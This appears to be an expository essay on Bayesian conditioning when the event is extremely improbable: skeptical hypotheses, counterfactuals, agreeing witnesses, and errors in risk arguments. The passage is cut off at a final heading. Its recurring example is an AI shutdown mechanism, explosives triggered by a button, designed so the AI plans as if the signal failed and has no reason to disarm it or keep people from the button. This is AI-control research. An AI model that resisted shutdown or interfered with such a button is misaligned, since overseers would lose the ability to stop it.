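# Conditioning on extremely improbable events: skeptical hypotheses, strange beliefs and unreliable counterfactuals

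## What does it mean to condition on an event?

Conditioning is the standard way to take an event into account in probability theory. A reasoner rules out every possibility in which the event does not happen and spreads its confidence over those that remain. Statisticians, philosophers and designers of AI systems use conditioning to learn from evidence and to work out what would be true if something had happened. It gives unsurprising answers for everyday events. But when the reasoner considers an event almost impossible, the remaining possibilities can be very odd, which makes the answers odd too.

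Suppose engineers put explosives inside a machine that runs an AI, and have someone ready to press a button that detonates them if the AI misbehaves. The wire from the button to the detonator is extremely reliable, but the engineers want the AI to plan as if it had failed, because an AI that plans this way has no need to disarm the explosives or keep people away from the button. The forum post *False thermodynamic miracles* and the discussion beneath it describe a version of this proposal in which only a freak burst of random noise could stop the signal.

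The simplest way to get such plans is to have the AI assume that the wire failed and reason from there. But the AI also knows that the wire is excellent, so it has to explain the failure. The explanation could be random noise, a saboteur, a forged maintenance record, or a test in which nothing is connected to anything. One reader of the post worried that, once the AI had good evidence against a freak accident, most of the remaining probability would go to strange hypotheses, such as a Cartesian demon that feeds the AI false experiences. He expected the AI's behavior to become erratic. Someone replied in the thread that the concern is real but looks solvable.

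### Degrees of belief and the ratio formula

Probability here means degree of belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* gives the example of a person who is sure that she is alive, fairly confident that she will stay alive until her next conference, and less confident that her talk there will go well. Someone who is 80 percent confident of a claim gives it probability 0.8. If exactly one of a list of cases must be true, their probabilities must be non-negative and sum to one.

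The probability of A conditional on E is the share of E's probability that lies in cases where A holds too:

P(A|E) = P(A and E) / P(E)

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003) illustrates this ratio formula with American mortality figures. Of about 275 million Americans alive on January 1, 2000, roughly 2.4 million died that year, so a randomly chosen American had a probability of 0.0087 of dying. About 16.6 million were 75 or older, and 1.36 million of those died. Conditional on being that old, the probability of death is 1.36/16.6, or 0.082. The reverse quantity, the probability that a person was 75 or older given that he or she died, is 1.36/2.4, or 0.57. People mix these two up constantly. (The formula needs P(E) to be greater than zero, since otherwise it divides by zero.)

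An agent can condition on E in two steps. It sets the probability of every case incompatible with E to zero, then multiplies the probabilities of all the other cases by the same factor so that they sum to one. Because the factor is the same, a remaining case that was twice as probable as another before conditioning is still twice as probable afterwards. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that E holds in both cases, so learning E is no reason to favor either.

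Preserving relative sizes is harmless when E is probable, because the common factor is then close to one. In the wire example, with invented numbers, a sound wire fails one time in a billion. There is a one-in-a-million chance that somebody has swapped it for a bad wire and forged the inspection record, and a bad wire fails one time in ten.

| Case | Probability before | Probability conditional on failure |
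|---|---|---|
| Sound wire, signal passes | about 0.999999 | 0 |
| Sound wire, signal fails | 0.000000001 | about 0.01 |
| Swapped wire, signal passes | 0.0000009 | 0 |
| Swapped wire, signal fails | 0.0000001 | about 0.99 |

Before conditioning on the failure, an engineer could safely ignore the possibility of a swapped wire. Afterwards, its probability is 99 percent. A failure through a swapped wire is still a hundred times as probable as a failure through a sound one, as it was before. Conditioning has removed the case in which everything works, which had almost all the probability, and multiplied the probabilities of the remaining cases by about ten million.

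The table does not show that conditioning is defective. In 1919, Eddington's expeditions observed the Sun bending starlight, as Einstein had predicted. The result surprised physicists and sharply raised their confidence in general relativity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains this rise by the same two steps: a large probability falls to zero, and the small ones scale up dramatically. A rule that kept the probabilities of neglected hypotheses low whatever the evidence would also have kept the probability of general relativity low.

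### Bayes' rule in odds form

Often an agent only wants to compare two explanations of E. For that purpose Bayes' rule has a convenient form, in which H₁ and H₂ are the competing hypotheses:

P(H₁|E) / P(H₂|E) = [P(H₁) / P(H₂)] × [P(E|H₁) / P(E|H₂)]

The likelihood, P(E|H), is the probability of the event E given the hypothesis H. Arbital's *Bayes' rule* states that the posterior odds of two hypotheses equal their prior odds times the likelihood ratio. This form of the rule does not include the overall probability of E, so an agent can compare two explanations without knowing how improbable the event was.

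In the mortality example, the prior odds that a random American died in 2000 are 2.4 million to 272.6 million, or about 1 to 114. Of those who died, 57 percent were 75 or older, compared with 5.6 percent of those who lived, so the likelihood ratio is about 10. Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives odds of death of roughly 1 to 11 for someone that old, which is the probability of 0.082 calculated earlier. In the wire example, the prior odds of a swap are about one to a million. The probability of failure is one in ten if the wire was swapped and one in a billion if it is sound, so the likelihood ratio is a hundred million. The posterior odds are therefore about 100 to 1 in favor of a swap.

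That last figure depends entirely on the prior of one in a million, which is made up, and the rules of probability do not supply a better number. Subjective Bayesians, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes them, permit any coherent priors. Objective Bayesians also require priors to be free from bias, but what that involves has long been disputed. In ordinary life, the choice of prior seldom matters for hypotheses as remote as a forged inspection record, because one in a million and one in a billion lead to the same actions. But once the agent conditions on the failure, the difference becomes very large. With a prior of one in a billion, the posterior odds would be 10 to 1 in favor of the sound wire.

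### Learning, supposing, and asking what would have been

The same calculation has different uses, and the most familiar is learning. When an engineer discovers that the wire has failed, she replaces her probability for each claim with her earlier probability for that claim conditional on the failure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this simple conditioning, and notes that it requires her to become absolutely certain that the wire has failed.

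Observation rarely delivers that. Jeffrey, in *Decision*, recalls walking on Broadway with his wife and seeing a man among police and cameramen who turned out to be Mayor Dinkins. By the end they had no doubt who he was, yet they could not have written down any statement about their sensations that had become certain and carried them to the conclusion. On Jeffrey's alternative, the observation moves the probability of E to some value q, which may be less than one, and the agent takes a weighted average:

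new P(A) = q × P(A|E) + (1 − q) × P(A|not E)

If a flickering warning light raises the engineer's confidence in a failure only to one half, her confidence in the swap rises to about 0.5 instead of 0.99. So a learner can doubt E and suspect that the light is faulty, which matters a good deal when E is improbable.

Someone who merely supposes E cannot respond that way, because she has observed nothing. She stipulates that the wire failed, keeps the rest of her beliefs as far as she can, and asks what else is then probably true. The ratio formula applies unchanged, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy interprets P(A|E) as a person's confidence in A on the supposition that E is a fact. Decision-makers routinely make suppositions. In Jeffrey's theory of choice, an agent rates each option by the utility it expects conditional on taking that option, including options it ends up rejecting.

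There are two kinds of supposition, however, and English marks the difference in its verbs. Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers* uses the standard pair of examples:

- If Oswald didn't shoot Kennedy, somebody else did.
- If Oswald hadn't shot Kennedy, somebody else would have.

Almost everyone accepts the sentence with "did", which philosophers call an indicative conditional. The listener treats Oswald's innocence as something she has just learned and fits it to everything else she knows. She still knows about the wounds, the funeral and the new president, so somebody else must have shot Kennedy. If O stands for "Oswald shot Kennedy" and K for "somebody else shot Kennedy", then P(K|not O) is close to one.

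The sentence with "would have" is a counterfactual conditional, and only someone who believes a second assassin was standing by will accept it. To judge it, a person pictures the world as it was until Oswald made his decision, changes that decision, and works out what follows. In most such pictures the motorcade drives on and Kennedy lives. The knowledge that someone killed Kennedy, which was the reason to accept the indicative, no longer applies because the killing comes after the changed decision.

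Counterfactuals can still use conditional probability if the agent conditions from a different standpoint. In *The Branchpoint Proposal and the Role of Counterfactuals*, Fernandes takes a counterfactual to indicate how probable the consequent is, conditional on the antecedent and some further facts, in a hypothetical scenario where the antecedent is as unsettled as possible. Such a scenario is easy to find for Oswald, since at some point he had not yet made up his mind. It is harder to find for the wire, because a failure has only a one-in-a-billion chance even in the instant before the signal enters. An agent that conditions on a failure from that standpoint still has to explain why it happened.

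The designer's question about the wire is counterfactual. He wants the AI to imagine the same building, staff and well-made wire, but with the signal not getting through. *JFK was not assassinated* states this requirement in terms of probabilities. Conditioning on the stipulated event should leave the probabilities of earlier facts about the same, while the probabilities of later facts can change. An AI that concludes from the failure that someone forged a record last year has changed its view of the past and will plan accordingly.

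*Un-manipulable counterfactuals* (Armstrong, 2015) proposes choosing the event so that ordinary conditioning gives the counterfactual. The designer picks a random process that the AI cannot influence, makes the thing he cares about depend on it, and has the AI condition on the unlikely outcome. If that outcome really is pure chance, and the AI is sure that it is, then the AI learns nothing about the past by conditioning on it, and conditioning gives the same result as the counterfactual. The proposal's weak point is that it requires the AI to be sure. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, replied to Armstrong that conditioning on extremely improbable events can lead to strange beliefs. His further objection applies even if the AI's view of the past stays intact. He guessed that if a button that works 99.999999 percent of the time failed, people would panic and turn the machine off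 anyway, and an AI planning for the failure would have to plan for that.

### Ordinary and skeptical hypotheses

Call the agent's normal picture of its situation the ordinary hypothesis, N. If N is true, the event E can happen, but only as a rare accident. A skeptical hypothesis, S, says that the agent's evidence or its normal picture is badly misleading, for example because someone is deceiving it, it is hallucinating, an instrument has broken, or it is living in a simulation. In the table above, N is the sound wire and S is the swapped wire with the forged record. A skeptical hypothesis need not be exotic, since people do forge inspection records. S is skeptical because the agent's grounds for trusting the wire would be worthless if S were true.

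*JFK was not assassinated* describes an agent that gives probability zero to Kennedy's assassination, which is equivalent to having conditioned on its never taking place. When the agent sees the same evidence as everyone else, it decides that the films are fakes, the witnesses are deluded, and the body belongs to a double or an actor. It would have found each of these hypotheses absurd beforehand, but accepts them now because it has ruled out the obvious explanation.

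The problem S causes depends on why the agent is conditioning. A learner who observes something wildly improbable must decide whether the world or her instruments are at fault, and an AI system that receives a bizarre prompt must similarly decide where it came from. If the learner gave the event probability zero, the ratio formula is undefined. An agent that supposes E while planning needs to know how small P(E|N) can get before S receives most of the probability conditional on E. An agent that evaluates its own actions by conditioning has the same problem when it considers an action it almost never takes. The designer with the wire wanted a counterfactual, so he must first decide whether to condition at all. He can look for an event that is safe to condition on, or he can have the AI intervene in a causal model, setting the failure by hand and leaving its causes unchanged.

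## Why does an improbable event make strange explanations likely?

In the wire example, a neglected explanation became the leading one because it made the failure far more likely than a sound wire did. That example used invented numbers, but the same thing happens with real reports. One of the best-known cases comes from research into extrasensory perception (ESP), the supposed ability to learn things without the senses.

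### Mrs Stewart's card guesses

In experiments that Soal and Bateman described in 1954, Gloria Stewart tried to identify cards by telepathy. Guessing would have given her one right answer in five, or about 7,420 hits over 37,100 trials, with a standard deviation of 77. She reportedly got 9,410. The physicist E. T. Jaynes analyzed this result in *Mrs Stewart’s telepathic powers*, a section of the chapter *Queer uses for probability theory* (2012) in his textbook *Probability Theory*. The chapter opens with a warning from the mathematician James Bernoulli that people who apply the rules of probability incautiously can go badly wrong.

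The small difference between a hit rate of 25 percent and the 20 percent expected from guessing puts the total 25.8 standard deviations above what guessing would give. The probability of getting exactly 9,410 hits by chance is about 3 × 10^-139. Before rejecting chance, Jaynes asks whether the result would be just as improbable if Mrs Stewart were telepathic. It would not, because if she could name the right card with probability 0.2536, her observed rate, the probability of exactly 9,410 hits would be about 0.005. The result is therefore roughly 10^136 times as likely under telepathy as under chance.

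Jaynes put his prior odds for ESP at about one to ten billion. If telepathy and chance were the only possibilities, the result would change those odds to 10^126 to 1 in favor of telepathy. He imagines the anger of an ESP researcher who has done this calculation and finds that other scientists still do not believe him.

The calculation leaves out the ways in which such a report could come about without either telepathy or luck. Jaynes was not at the experiment, and all he could confirm was that somebody had published the figures. Someone might have kept careless records. Mrs Stewart might have amused herself with a hidden mirror, or the experimenters might have left out her bad days or invented the whole thing. Jaynes calls all of these deception, whether or not anyone intended to deceive. Writing T for telepathy, C for chance, D for deception and R for the report, the probability of telepathy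 becomes:

P(T|R) = P(T)P(R|T) / [P(T)P(R|T) + P(C)P(R|C) + P(D)P(R|D)]

The term for chance is small enough to ignore. Jaynes supposes that deception could produce the reported figures about as easily as real telepathy could, so those two likelihoods cancel and the probability of telepathy given the report is about P(T) / [P(T) + P(D)]. He considered each deception hypothesis more probable than ESP to begin with, so the report could never convince him of ESP.

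Suppose a reader gives deception a prior of one in a thousand and shares Jaynes's prior for ESP. After reading the report, she is almost certain of deception, and her probability for telepathy is about one in ten million. If Mrs Stewart guessed more cards at the same hit rate, this would strengthen the evidence against chance but would not change the odds between telepathy and deception. The exact improbability of the score hardly matters either. Jaynes points out that a common approximation exaggerates the evidence against chance by more than eight orders of magnitude in this case, but even an error that large does not change those odds.

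On the numbers above, a sensational report raises the reader's confidence in telepathy a thousandfold, from one in ten billion to one in ten million, but no further, and she loses trust in the report. Jaynes therefore goes a little too far when he writes that such reports have the opposite of their intended effect.

Jaynes argues more broadly that data can revive hypotheses that had seemed dead. Nobody reading an ordinary laboratory report considers hidden mirrors, and ignoring them does no harm as long as some ordinary hypothesis gives the data a reasonable probability. But when the data are very improbable under every ordinary hypothesis, the conclusion depends on the neglected ones. Jaynes adds that later critics found further evidence of deception in Soal's experiments. Doubters who reason this way can also be wrong, however. In Laplace's youth, educated people dismissed reports of stones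 falling from the sky as folklore. They changed their minds after the fall at Laigle in 1803, which left fragments for French scientists to study.

### A hundred heads and a hundred mixed flips

Very improbable things happen all the time, so a reasoner shouldn't distrust her instruments just because one has happened. If she flips a fair coin 100 times, every exact sequence of heads and tails has the same probability, 2^-100, or about 8 × 10^-31. She is certain to see a sequence that improbable, but she would suspect a rigged coin if she saw 100 heads and not if she saw a typical mix of heads and tails.

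An improbable event can make a strange explanation likely if that explanation gives the event a much higher probability than the ordinary one does. Suppose one coin in a million has two heads and the rest are fair. Each head doubles the odds that the coin being tossed is two-headed, since a two-headed coin always lands heads and a fair one does so half the time. A single tail would rule out a two-headed coin. After ten heads in a row, the odds that the coin is two-headed are still only about 1 to 1,000. After 20 they are roughly even, and after 30 they are about 1,000 to 1 in favor.

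A suspicious observer could still propose that somebody rigged the flips to produce the exact mixed sequence she saw. That hypothesis makes the sequence certain, but there are 2^100 such hypotheses, one for each possible sequence. If nothing singles out this one, it gets only 2^-100 of the probability she gives to rigging in general. This low prior probability cancels the gain in likelihood, so her confidence in rigging does not change. If a magician had handed her a sealed envelope beforehand and the sequence written inside matched the flips, the mixed sequence would be as suspicious as 100 heads, because rigging would make that match likely.

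So improbability matters only where some rival hypothesis makes the event much more likely. But it does limit how much the event can raise a rival's odds. A likelihood cannot exceed one, so the ratio P(E|S) / P(E|N) cannot exceed 1 / P(E|N). An event with probability one in ten under the ordinary hypothesis can multiply the odds of a skeptical hypothesis by at most ten. If the event's probability is one in a billion, the odds can grow by a factor of up to a billion. That is enough to make some hypotheses that people normally ignore plausible, though whether they become more probable than the ordinary hypothesis also depends on their priors.

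### Witnesses who agree too well

Many pieces of unremarkable evidence can also make a strange explanation likely when they all point the same way. In *Too good to be true*, Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016) model a police line-up in which one witness after another picks out the same suspect. They show that if there is a small chance that something is wrong with the line-up itself, an additional witness doesn't always make guilt more certain.

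The error rates in their model come from an experiment in which people watched a simulated crime and then tried to identify the culprit. In a properly run line-up, a witness picks a guilty suspect 52 percent of the time and an innocent one about 13 percent of the time. There is a 1 percent chance that the line-up is biased, perhaps because the suspect stands out or the police steer the witnesses toward him, and then every witness has a 90 percent chance of picking him whether he is guilty or not. The prior probability of guilt is one half. The table is calculated from these figures.

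| Witnesses, all picking the suspect | Guilt, if bias is impossible | Guilt, with a 1% chance of bias | Probability that the line-up was biased |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 79% | 3% |
| 3 | 98% | 94% | 9% |
| 5 | 99.9% | 88% | 24% |
| 10 | over 99.99% | 59% | 83% |
| 13 | over 99.99% | 52% | 96% |

With a 1 percent chance that the line-up is biased, the probability of guilt starts at one half, peaks below 95 percent at three witnesses, and falls almost back to one half by the thirteenth. This happens because real witnesses are unreliable. Even if the suspect is guilty and the line-up is fair, ten witnesses out of ten will pick him only about once in 700 cases, while a biased line-up produces the same result about a third of the time. Even if only one line-up in 10,000 is biased, the probability of guilt peaks at five witnesses, and ten witnesses who agree are weaker evidence of guilt than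 three.

A rule in ancient Jewish law fits this analysis. The Sanhedrin, which tried most capital cases with 23 judges, acquitted a defendant if every judge voted to convict. Gunn and colleagues calculate that, with plausible error rates, this rule would have considerably reduced the risk of convicting an innocent person. They concede that the judges talked to one another, so the exact probabilities are unlikely to be correct.

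Their other example involves a far smaller failure rate. Cryptographic software often needs to check that a number is prime, and one standard test lets a non-prime number through at most a quarter of the time. Repeating the test 64 times should bring the risk of error down to 2^-128. But the test runs on a physical computer, and Gunn and colleagues estimate the probability that, over a month, a memory error flips one critical bit and makes the program accept every number it checks at about 2.6 × 10^-13. After about 21 repetitions, this hardware fault is a bigger risk than the test's own errors, and further repetitions barely reduce the total risk. The true risk after 64 repetitions is more than 2^80 times the 2^-128 calculated from the test alone.

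These results depend on a failure that affects all the evidence at once and makes it worthless. Gunn and colleagues show that when a failure leaves the evidence slightly informative, confidence falls as the failure becomes more probable, then rises again once there is enough of the weak evidence to settle the question.

Agreement between witnesses can also reduce the suspicion of error. *Relative plausibility versus probabilism* (2026), a paper on proof in court, considers two witnesses who independently tell the same unusual story. One account alone might sound invented, but the two accounts together can be stronger evidence than the sum of the two testimonies, because liars working separately would be very unlikely to invent the same story.

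The two analyses are consistent because they concern different kinds of failure. Suppose a lying witness has a one-in-a-thousand chance of making up this particular story. The probability that three independent liars would all tell it is then one in a billion, but they would be likely to match if they had agreed on the story beforehand. Agreement is therefore strong evidence against separate errors, but not against shared ones such as collusion or a biased line-up. The skeptical hypotheses that become plausible again after a long run of consistent evidence are those in which a single hidden cause explains all of it.

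### Blaming an auxiliary hypothesis

A hidden failure is one example of a general problem in testing theories. Scientists can never test a theory by itself. They also have to assume that the telescope works, that nobody has mixed up the samples, and that nothing else is disturbing the result. Philosophers call these assumptions auxiliary hypotheses. A failed prediction shows only that the theory or at least one auxiliary hypothesis is false. This is the Duhem–Quine thesis, named after Pierre Duhem and W. V. Quine.

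*How to never be wrong* (Gershman, 2018) describes how probability theory divides the blame for a failed prediction between a theory and the assumptions used with it. Astronomers discovered Uranus in 1781 and found that its orbit did not match the predictions of Newton's theory of gravitation. Le Verrier and Adams kept Newton's theory and dropped the assumption that there were no further planets. In 1845 they showed that an unseen planet could explain the irregularities, and a year later astronomers saw Neptune through a telescope.

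Call the central theory h, the auxiliary hypothesis a, and the surprising observation d. In the simplest case, d rules out h and a being true together but has no other effect. Gershman takes the resulting formula from the philosopher Michael Strevens:

P(h|d) = P(h) × [1 − P(a|h)] / [1 − P(a|h) × P(h)]

This is ordinary conditioning, which removes the case where h and a are both true. If the theory has a prior of 0.9 and the auxiliary hypothesis has a prior of 0.5, the theory's probability falls only to 0.82. If both priors are 0.9, it falls to 0.47. An agent can therefore keep believing a well-supported theory after a failed prediction without being biased or stubborn.

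The effect is much stronger for a theory as successful as Newton's. Suppose an astronomer gives it a probability of 0.999999 and is 99 percent sure that there are no more planets, whether or not Newton is right. Observing Uranus lowers her confidence in Newton only to 0.9999. Her confidence that there are no more planets falls from 0.99 to about 0.0001.

Gershman acknowledges that the formula relies on a strong assumption. It treats the observation d as certain in every remaining case, so if a is false, whatever replaces it must predict d. But most imaginable planets would not disturb Uranus in the right way. If only one in a thousand would, the astronomer's confidence in Newton drops to about 0.91, even if every alternative to Newton's theory predicts the orbit perfectly. Gershman defends the assumption on psychological grounds, arguing that people expect only a few auxiliary hypotheses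 to be true and expect causes to work reliably. In one experiment he cites, four-year-olds who saw a cause work only some of the time inferred that something hidden was blocking it. This is evidence about how people reason, but it does not show that the assumption is true.

Gershman also describes an experiment in which he, Dorfman, Bhui and Hughes controlled the auxiliary hypothesis. Participants chose between two mines, each with its own fixed probability of yielding gold instead of rocks. In one version, a tycoon sometimes secretly replaced the contents with gold, and in the other, a bandit sometimes replaced them with rocks. Rocks are more informative about a mine in the tycoon's version, because he never puts them there. Participants did learn more from bad outcomes with the tycoon than with the bandit. They were somewhat too optimistic overall, but they discounted evidence more when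 they had reason to think somebody had tampered with it.

Many skeptical hypotheses amount to the failure of an auxiliary hypothesis. For example, physicists once measured neutrinos apparently traveling faster than light because their detectors were faulty. Anyone who suspected the detectors from the start was reasoning in line with the formula, because there was far more evidence for relativity than for the reliability of one piece of equipment.

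### Can an agent explain anything away?

If an agent can explain one surprise by blaming a failed auxiliary hypothesis, it seems that it could explain every surprise this way and never have to change its mind. Gershman's example is Holocaust denial. Deniers have to explain why the Jewish population of Europe fell by six million. If they say that the missing people emigrated, their claim conflicts with immigration statistics. If they then say that the statistics are false, they have to explain why anybody falsified them, and so on.

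The first reply is that each of these excuses lowers the prior probability of the whole account. If five independent excuses each have a generous probability of one in ten, their joint probability is one in 100,000. Gershman similarly notes that a new auxiliary hypothesis matters only if its probability is appreciable compared with that of the theory it protects. This reply works well against long chains of excuses, but less well against a single sweeping one. Someone who already believes that a secret group controls all the records needs no new assumption for each document. A Cartesian demon is the extreme case, since one assumption seems to cover every experience an agent could have.

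The coin flips suggest why even the demon hypothesis must trade likelihood against prior probability. If the demon might show the agent anything at all, each particular experience has a tiny probability, just as a particular mixed sequence does if the flips are rigged in some unspecified way. The agent can raise that likelihood by supposing that the demon wanted to produce exactly this experience, but a demon with such specific wishes has a lower prior. An event therefore raises the probability of deception most when a deceiver would have an evident reason to produce it. Mrs Stewart's score is one such event, because anyone faking telepathy would want a total well above chance.

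Still, all of this depends on the agent's priors. An agent that starts out thinking deception is common can explain away a lot of evidence without making an arithmetic mistake. Gershman considers the same complaint about Bayesian psychology, that researchers can fit any behavior by choosing convenient priors. He answers that Bayes' rule allows only one posterior once someone has measured the prior and the likelihood independently. That is a good test of whether a person follows the rule, but it cannot show that her priors were sensible.

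Testing an explanation's further predictions is a way to check it without relying on priors alone. In the 1920s, Pettersson's assistants reported flashes on a screen that would have been evidence of charged particles, while Rutherford's assistants saw none. Rutherford's colleague James Chadwick settled the matter by testing Pettersson's assistants when no particles could have been emitted. They reported flashes at the same rate, as would be expected if they were unreliable observers.

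Jaynes used the same kind of check to defend himself. He and G. L. Bretthorst had developed a method of analyzing signals that improved resolution by orders of magnitude, but other researchers did not believe them at first. Jaynes thought a claim of 50 percent improvement would have convinced them at once, because that would have seemed more plausible to them than the two men being charlatans. He and Bretthorst gave away their programs so that doubters could try the method on data they chose themselves, and those trials would have failed if the claims had been false.

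But such checks can take a long time. After his success with Neptune, Le Verrier used the same reasoning to explain an anomaly in Mercury's orbit by proposing another unseen planet, Vulcan. Several astronomers reported seeing it. Le Verrier died believing in Vulcan, long before Einstein's general relativity explained the anomaly without an extra planet. Some skeptical hypotheses are even harder to test because they predict the same later observations as the ordinary hypothesis. If a perfect simulation would show the agent everything the real world would, no later observation can change the odds between the two.

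An agent that only supposes an event cannot run any of these checks. An engineer who sees the wire fail can dig it up and find out whether somebody swapped it. An AI that plans on the supposition that the wire has failed has no broken wire to examine, so it has only the priors and likelihoods it started with.

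## How improbable can an event be before skeptical hypotheses take over?

An agent that only supposes an event cannot investigate it, so it has to know beforehand whether the event is safe to condition on. If the agent can assign rough probabilities to its skeptical hypotheses, it can determine this with a short calculation.

### The safe lower bound

Suppose E can only happen if either the ordinary hypothesis N or a skeptical hypothesis S is true. Conditional on E, the probability of S is then:

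P(S|E) = P(S)P(E|S) / [P(S)P(E|S) + P(N)P(E|N)]

Let d be the largest share that the designer is willing to leave to S. Requiring P(S|E) to be no larger than d, and rearranging, gives:

P(N)P(E|N) ≥ P(S)P(E|S) × (1 − d)/d

If d is 1 percent, then (1 − d)/d is 99, so E must be at least 99 times as likely to happen in the ordinary way as in the skeptical way. Dividing both sides by P(N), which is usually close to one, gives the safe lower bound, the smallest P(E|N) that meets this condition. If there are several skeptical hypotheses, the designer first adds up P(S)P(E|S) for all of them.

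In the wire example, the chance of a swapped wire is one in a million, and a swapped wire fails one time in ten. With d at 1 percent, the safe lower bound is about one in 100,000. The sound wire fails one time in a billion, so it is about 10,000 times too reliable. A designer who wants the AI to think about an ordinary failure would do better with a less reliable wire, because improving the wire makes ordinary failures rarer without making failures from a swapped wire any rarer.

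### A random-bit device that might be stuck

Suppose the designer gives up on the wire and uses a device that produces random bits, which he labels heads and tails. He can make his event as rare as he likes by requiring a longer run of tails. But the device has a one-in-a-million chance of being stuck on tails, and each extra tail doubles the odds that it is stuck, as each head did for the two-headed coin.

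| Tails in a row | Probability if the device works | Probability that it is stuck, conditional on the run |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 1,024 | 0.1% |
| 13 | 1 in 8,192 | 0.8% |
| 20 | about 1 in a million | 51% |
| 40 | about 1 in a trillion | 99.9999% |

With d at 1 percent, the limit is 13 tails. At 40 tails, the odds are a million to one in favor of the device being stuck. A cautious designer might choose 40 tails so that the event almost never happens. The AI would then plan for a world with a broken device and whatever else it associates with broken devices.

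He can do better with two separately made devices that must each produce ten tails. If both work, the probability is still about one in a million. But if one is stuck, the other still has to produce ten tails by luck, so the probability that anything is stuck, conditional on the event, falls from 51 percent to about 0.2 percent. This works only if the faults are independent. If there is also a one-in-a-million chance of a fault that freezes both devices at once, the probability of a fault goes back to about one half.

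### Why there is no universal number

No single cutoff, such as "never condition on anything rarer than one in 10,000", works for every event. That figure is roughly right for the run of tails, but only because a stuck device would produce that run every time. If the designer picks a mixed pattern of 20 heads and tails instead, a device stuck on tails can't produce it. A device that endlessly repeats some arbitrary stored pattern could, but conditioning on the mixed pattern doesn't make that fault more probable, just as the mixed coin flips didn't make rigging more probable.

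Sabotage is different because once the designer has made something important depend on a particular pattern, anyone who wants that thing to happen has a reason to force exactly that pattern. The table uses invented priors to show how far the bound can move.

| Skeptical hypothesis and event | Prior | Probability it gives to the event | Safe lower bound, with d at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Device stuck on tails; run of tails | 1 in a million | 1 | about 1 in 10,000 |
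| Device stuck on tails; mixed pattern | 1 in a million | 0 | none |
| Saboteur forces the chosen pattern | 1 in a billion | 1 | about 1 in 10 million |
| Agent hallucinates; agent seems to see the pattern | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in a million |

The last row applies only if the agent conditions on seeming to see the pattern, not on the device's actual output, because a hallucination cannot make the device produce anything. A designer can therefore remove some skeptical hypotheses by specifying the event carefully.

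Real failure rates vary even more than these invented ones. The hidden failures that Gunn and colleagues study have prior probabilities from one in 10 to one in 10^19.

### When the calculation itself may be wrong

All of this takes P(E|N) at face value, but somebody had to calculate it. In *Probing the Improbable* (2008), Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg ask what happens when the chance of a mistake in such a calculation is larger than the probability it arrives at. They are interested in catastrophes. Suppose a scientific report puts the probability of some disaster at one in a billion. That figure is really the probability of the disaster if the report's argument is sound. Writing X for the disaster and A for the argument being sound, the probability the reader wants is:

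P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A)

Suppose she thinks there is one chance in a thousand that the argument is flawed, and one chance in a thousand of disaster if it is. The second term is then one in a million, so her probability of disaster should be about a thousand times the report's figure. If the disaster happened, she should be about 99.9 percent sure that the report was wrong. The skeptical hypothesis here is that the argument is flawed, and a probability of one in a billion is far below the safe lower bound.

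The possibility that an argument is flawed also limits how small a probability it can support. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Mangano, speaking in Oxford about the chance that the Large Hadron Collider would create a disastrous black hole, mentioned probabilities below 10^-40. If a listener thinks the reasoning has a one-in-a-million chance of being flawed, and that disaster has a one-in-a-million chance of happening if it is, her own figure should be about 10^-12, whether the physicist's number is 10^-40 or 10^-400.

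Careful arguments are flawed often enough that it is hard to believe any one of them has less than a one-in-a-billion chance of error. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that if all journals were scrutinized as closely as the leading ones, they would retract between one paper in 1,000 and one in 100. They also cite a check of papers in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* that found errors in about 11 percent of statistical results. In 1954, the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model left out a reaction involving lithium-7. These figures come from very different fields, though, and most of the mistakes had nothing to do with tiny probabilities.

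A more relevant case is a safety analysis for an earlier particle collider at Brookhaven. It put the risk of creating a dangerous form of matter below 2 × 10^-9 per year, using an argument of about 30 steps. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of containing a mistake, the whole argument would have about a 0.3 percent chance of being flawed. The argument did have a gap, because it relied on the Earth and Moon having survived natural collisions of the same kind, and observers can only find themselves on a planet that has survived. Tegmark and Bostrom pointed this out after the collider had been running for five years. Their corrected estimate was even lower, at less than 10^-12 per year.

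That outcome shows that P(X|not A), the probability of disaster if the argument fails, matters most. Historical error rates help estimate P(not A) but provide almost no information about P(X|not A), which Ord and colleagues admit is the hardest term to estimate. For the Large Hadron Collider, they suppose that society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths and that the safety argument has one chance in 10,000 of being flawed. The risk is then acceptable only if the probability of disaster given a flaw is below 0.15 percent. They think a probability that low needs its own argument. A physicist who sees no plausible way for the collider to destroy the Earth could reply that 0.15 percent is absurdly high, and the method Ord and colleagues use cannot settle that dispute.

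If a report puts a risk at one in a billion, allowing for error nearly always raises the estimate, because there is very little room below that figure and a great deal above it. Ord and colleagues accept that for moderate probabilities, a possible error could just as easily mean that the risk is lower than the report claims. They also apply the method to their own paper. Even if there were a 90 percent chance that they are wrong and readers should take such reports at face value, the reader's probability in the first example would still be about one in 10 million, a hundred times the report's figure.

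Lottery organizers justify probabilities below one in a million every week. Even if their argument that the draw is fair is flawed, a particular stranger's ticket is still very unlikely to win, because most ways of rigging a lottery would favor someone else. The lowest probability they can justify is much higher for an organizer's relative, whom a rigged draw is more likely to favor.

Independent arguments lower the limit further, just as a second random-bit device did. In a 2008 safety study, Giddings and Mangano give three arguments, all of which would have to fail for there to be any danger from black holes made by the collider. The first is that the black holes would evaporate almost at once. The second is that black holes that did not evaporate would probably keep their electric charge, in which case natural ones would already have done visible damage. The third is that even stable,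 neutral black holes would either grow too slowly to matter or already have destroyed white dwarfs and neutron stars that astronomers can still see.

Mathematicians have a similar remedy for the hardware errors that limit randomized tests for prime numbers. *Primes in geometric series and finite permutation groups* (2020) describes a slower method that also produces a certificate that someone else can check on another machine.

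### Experiences that would change the agent's mind

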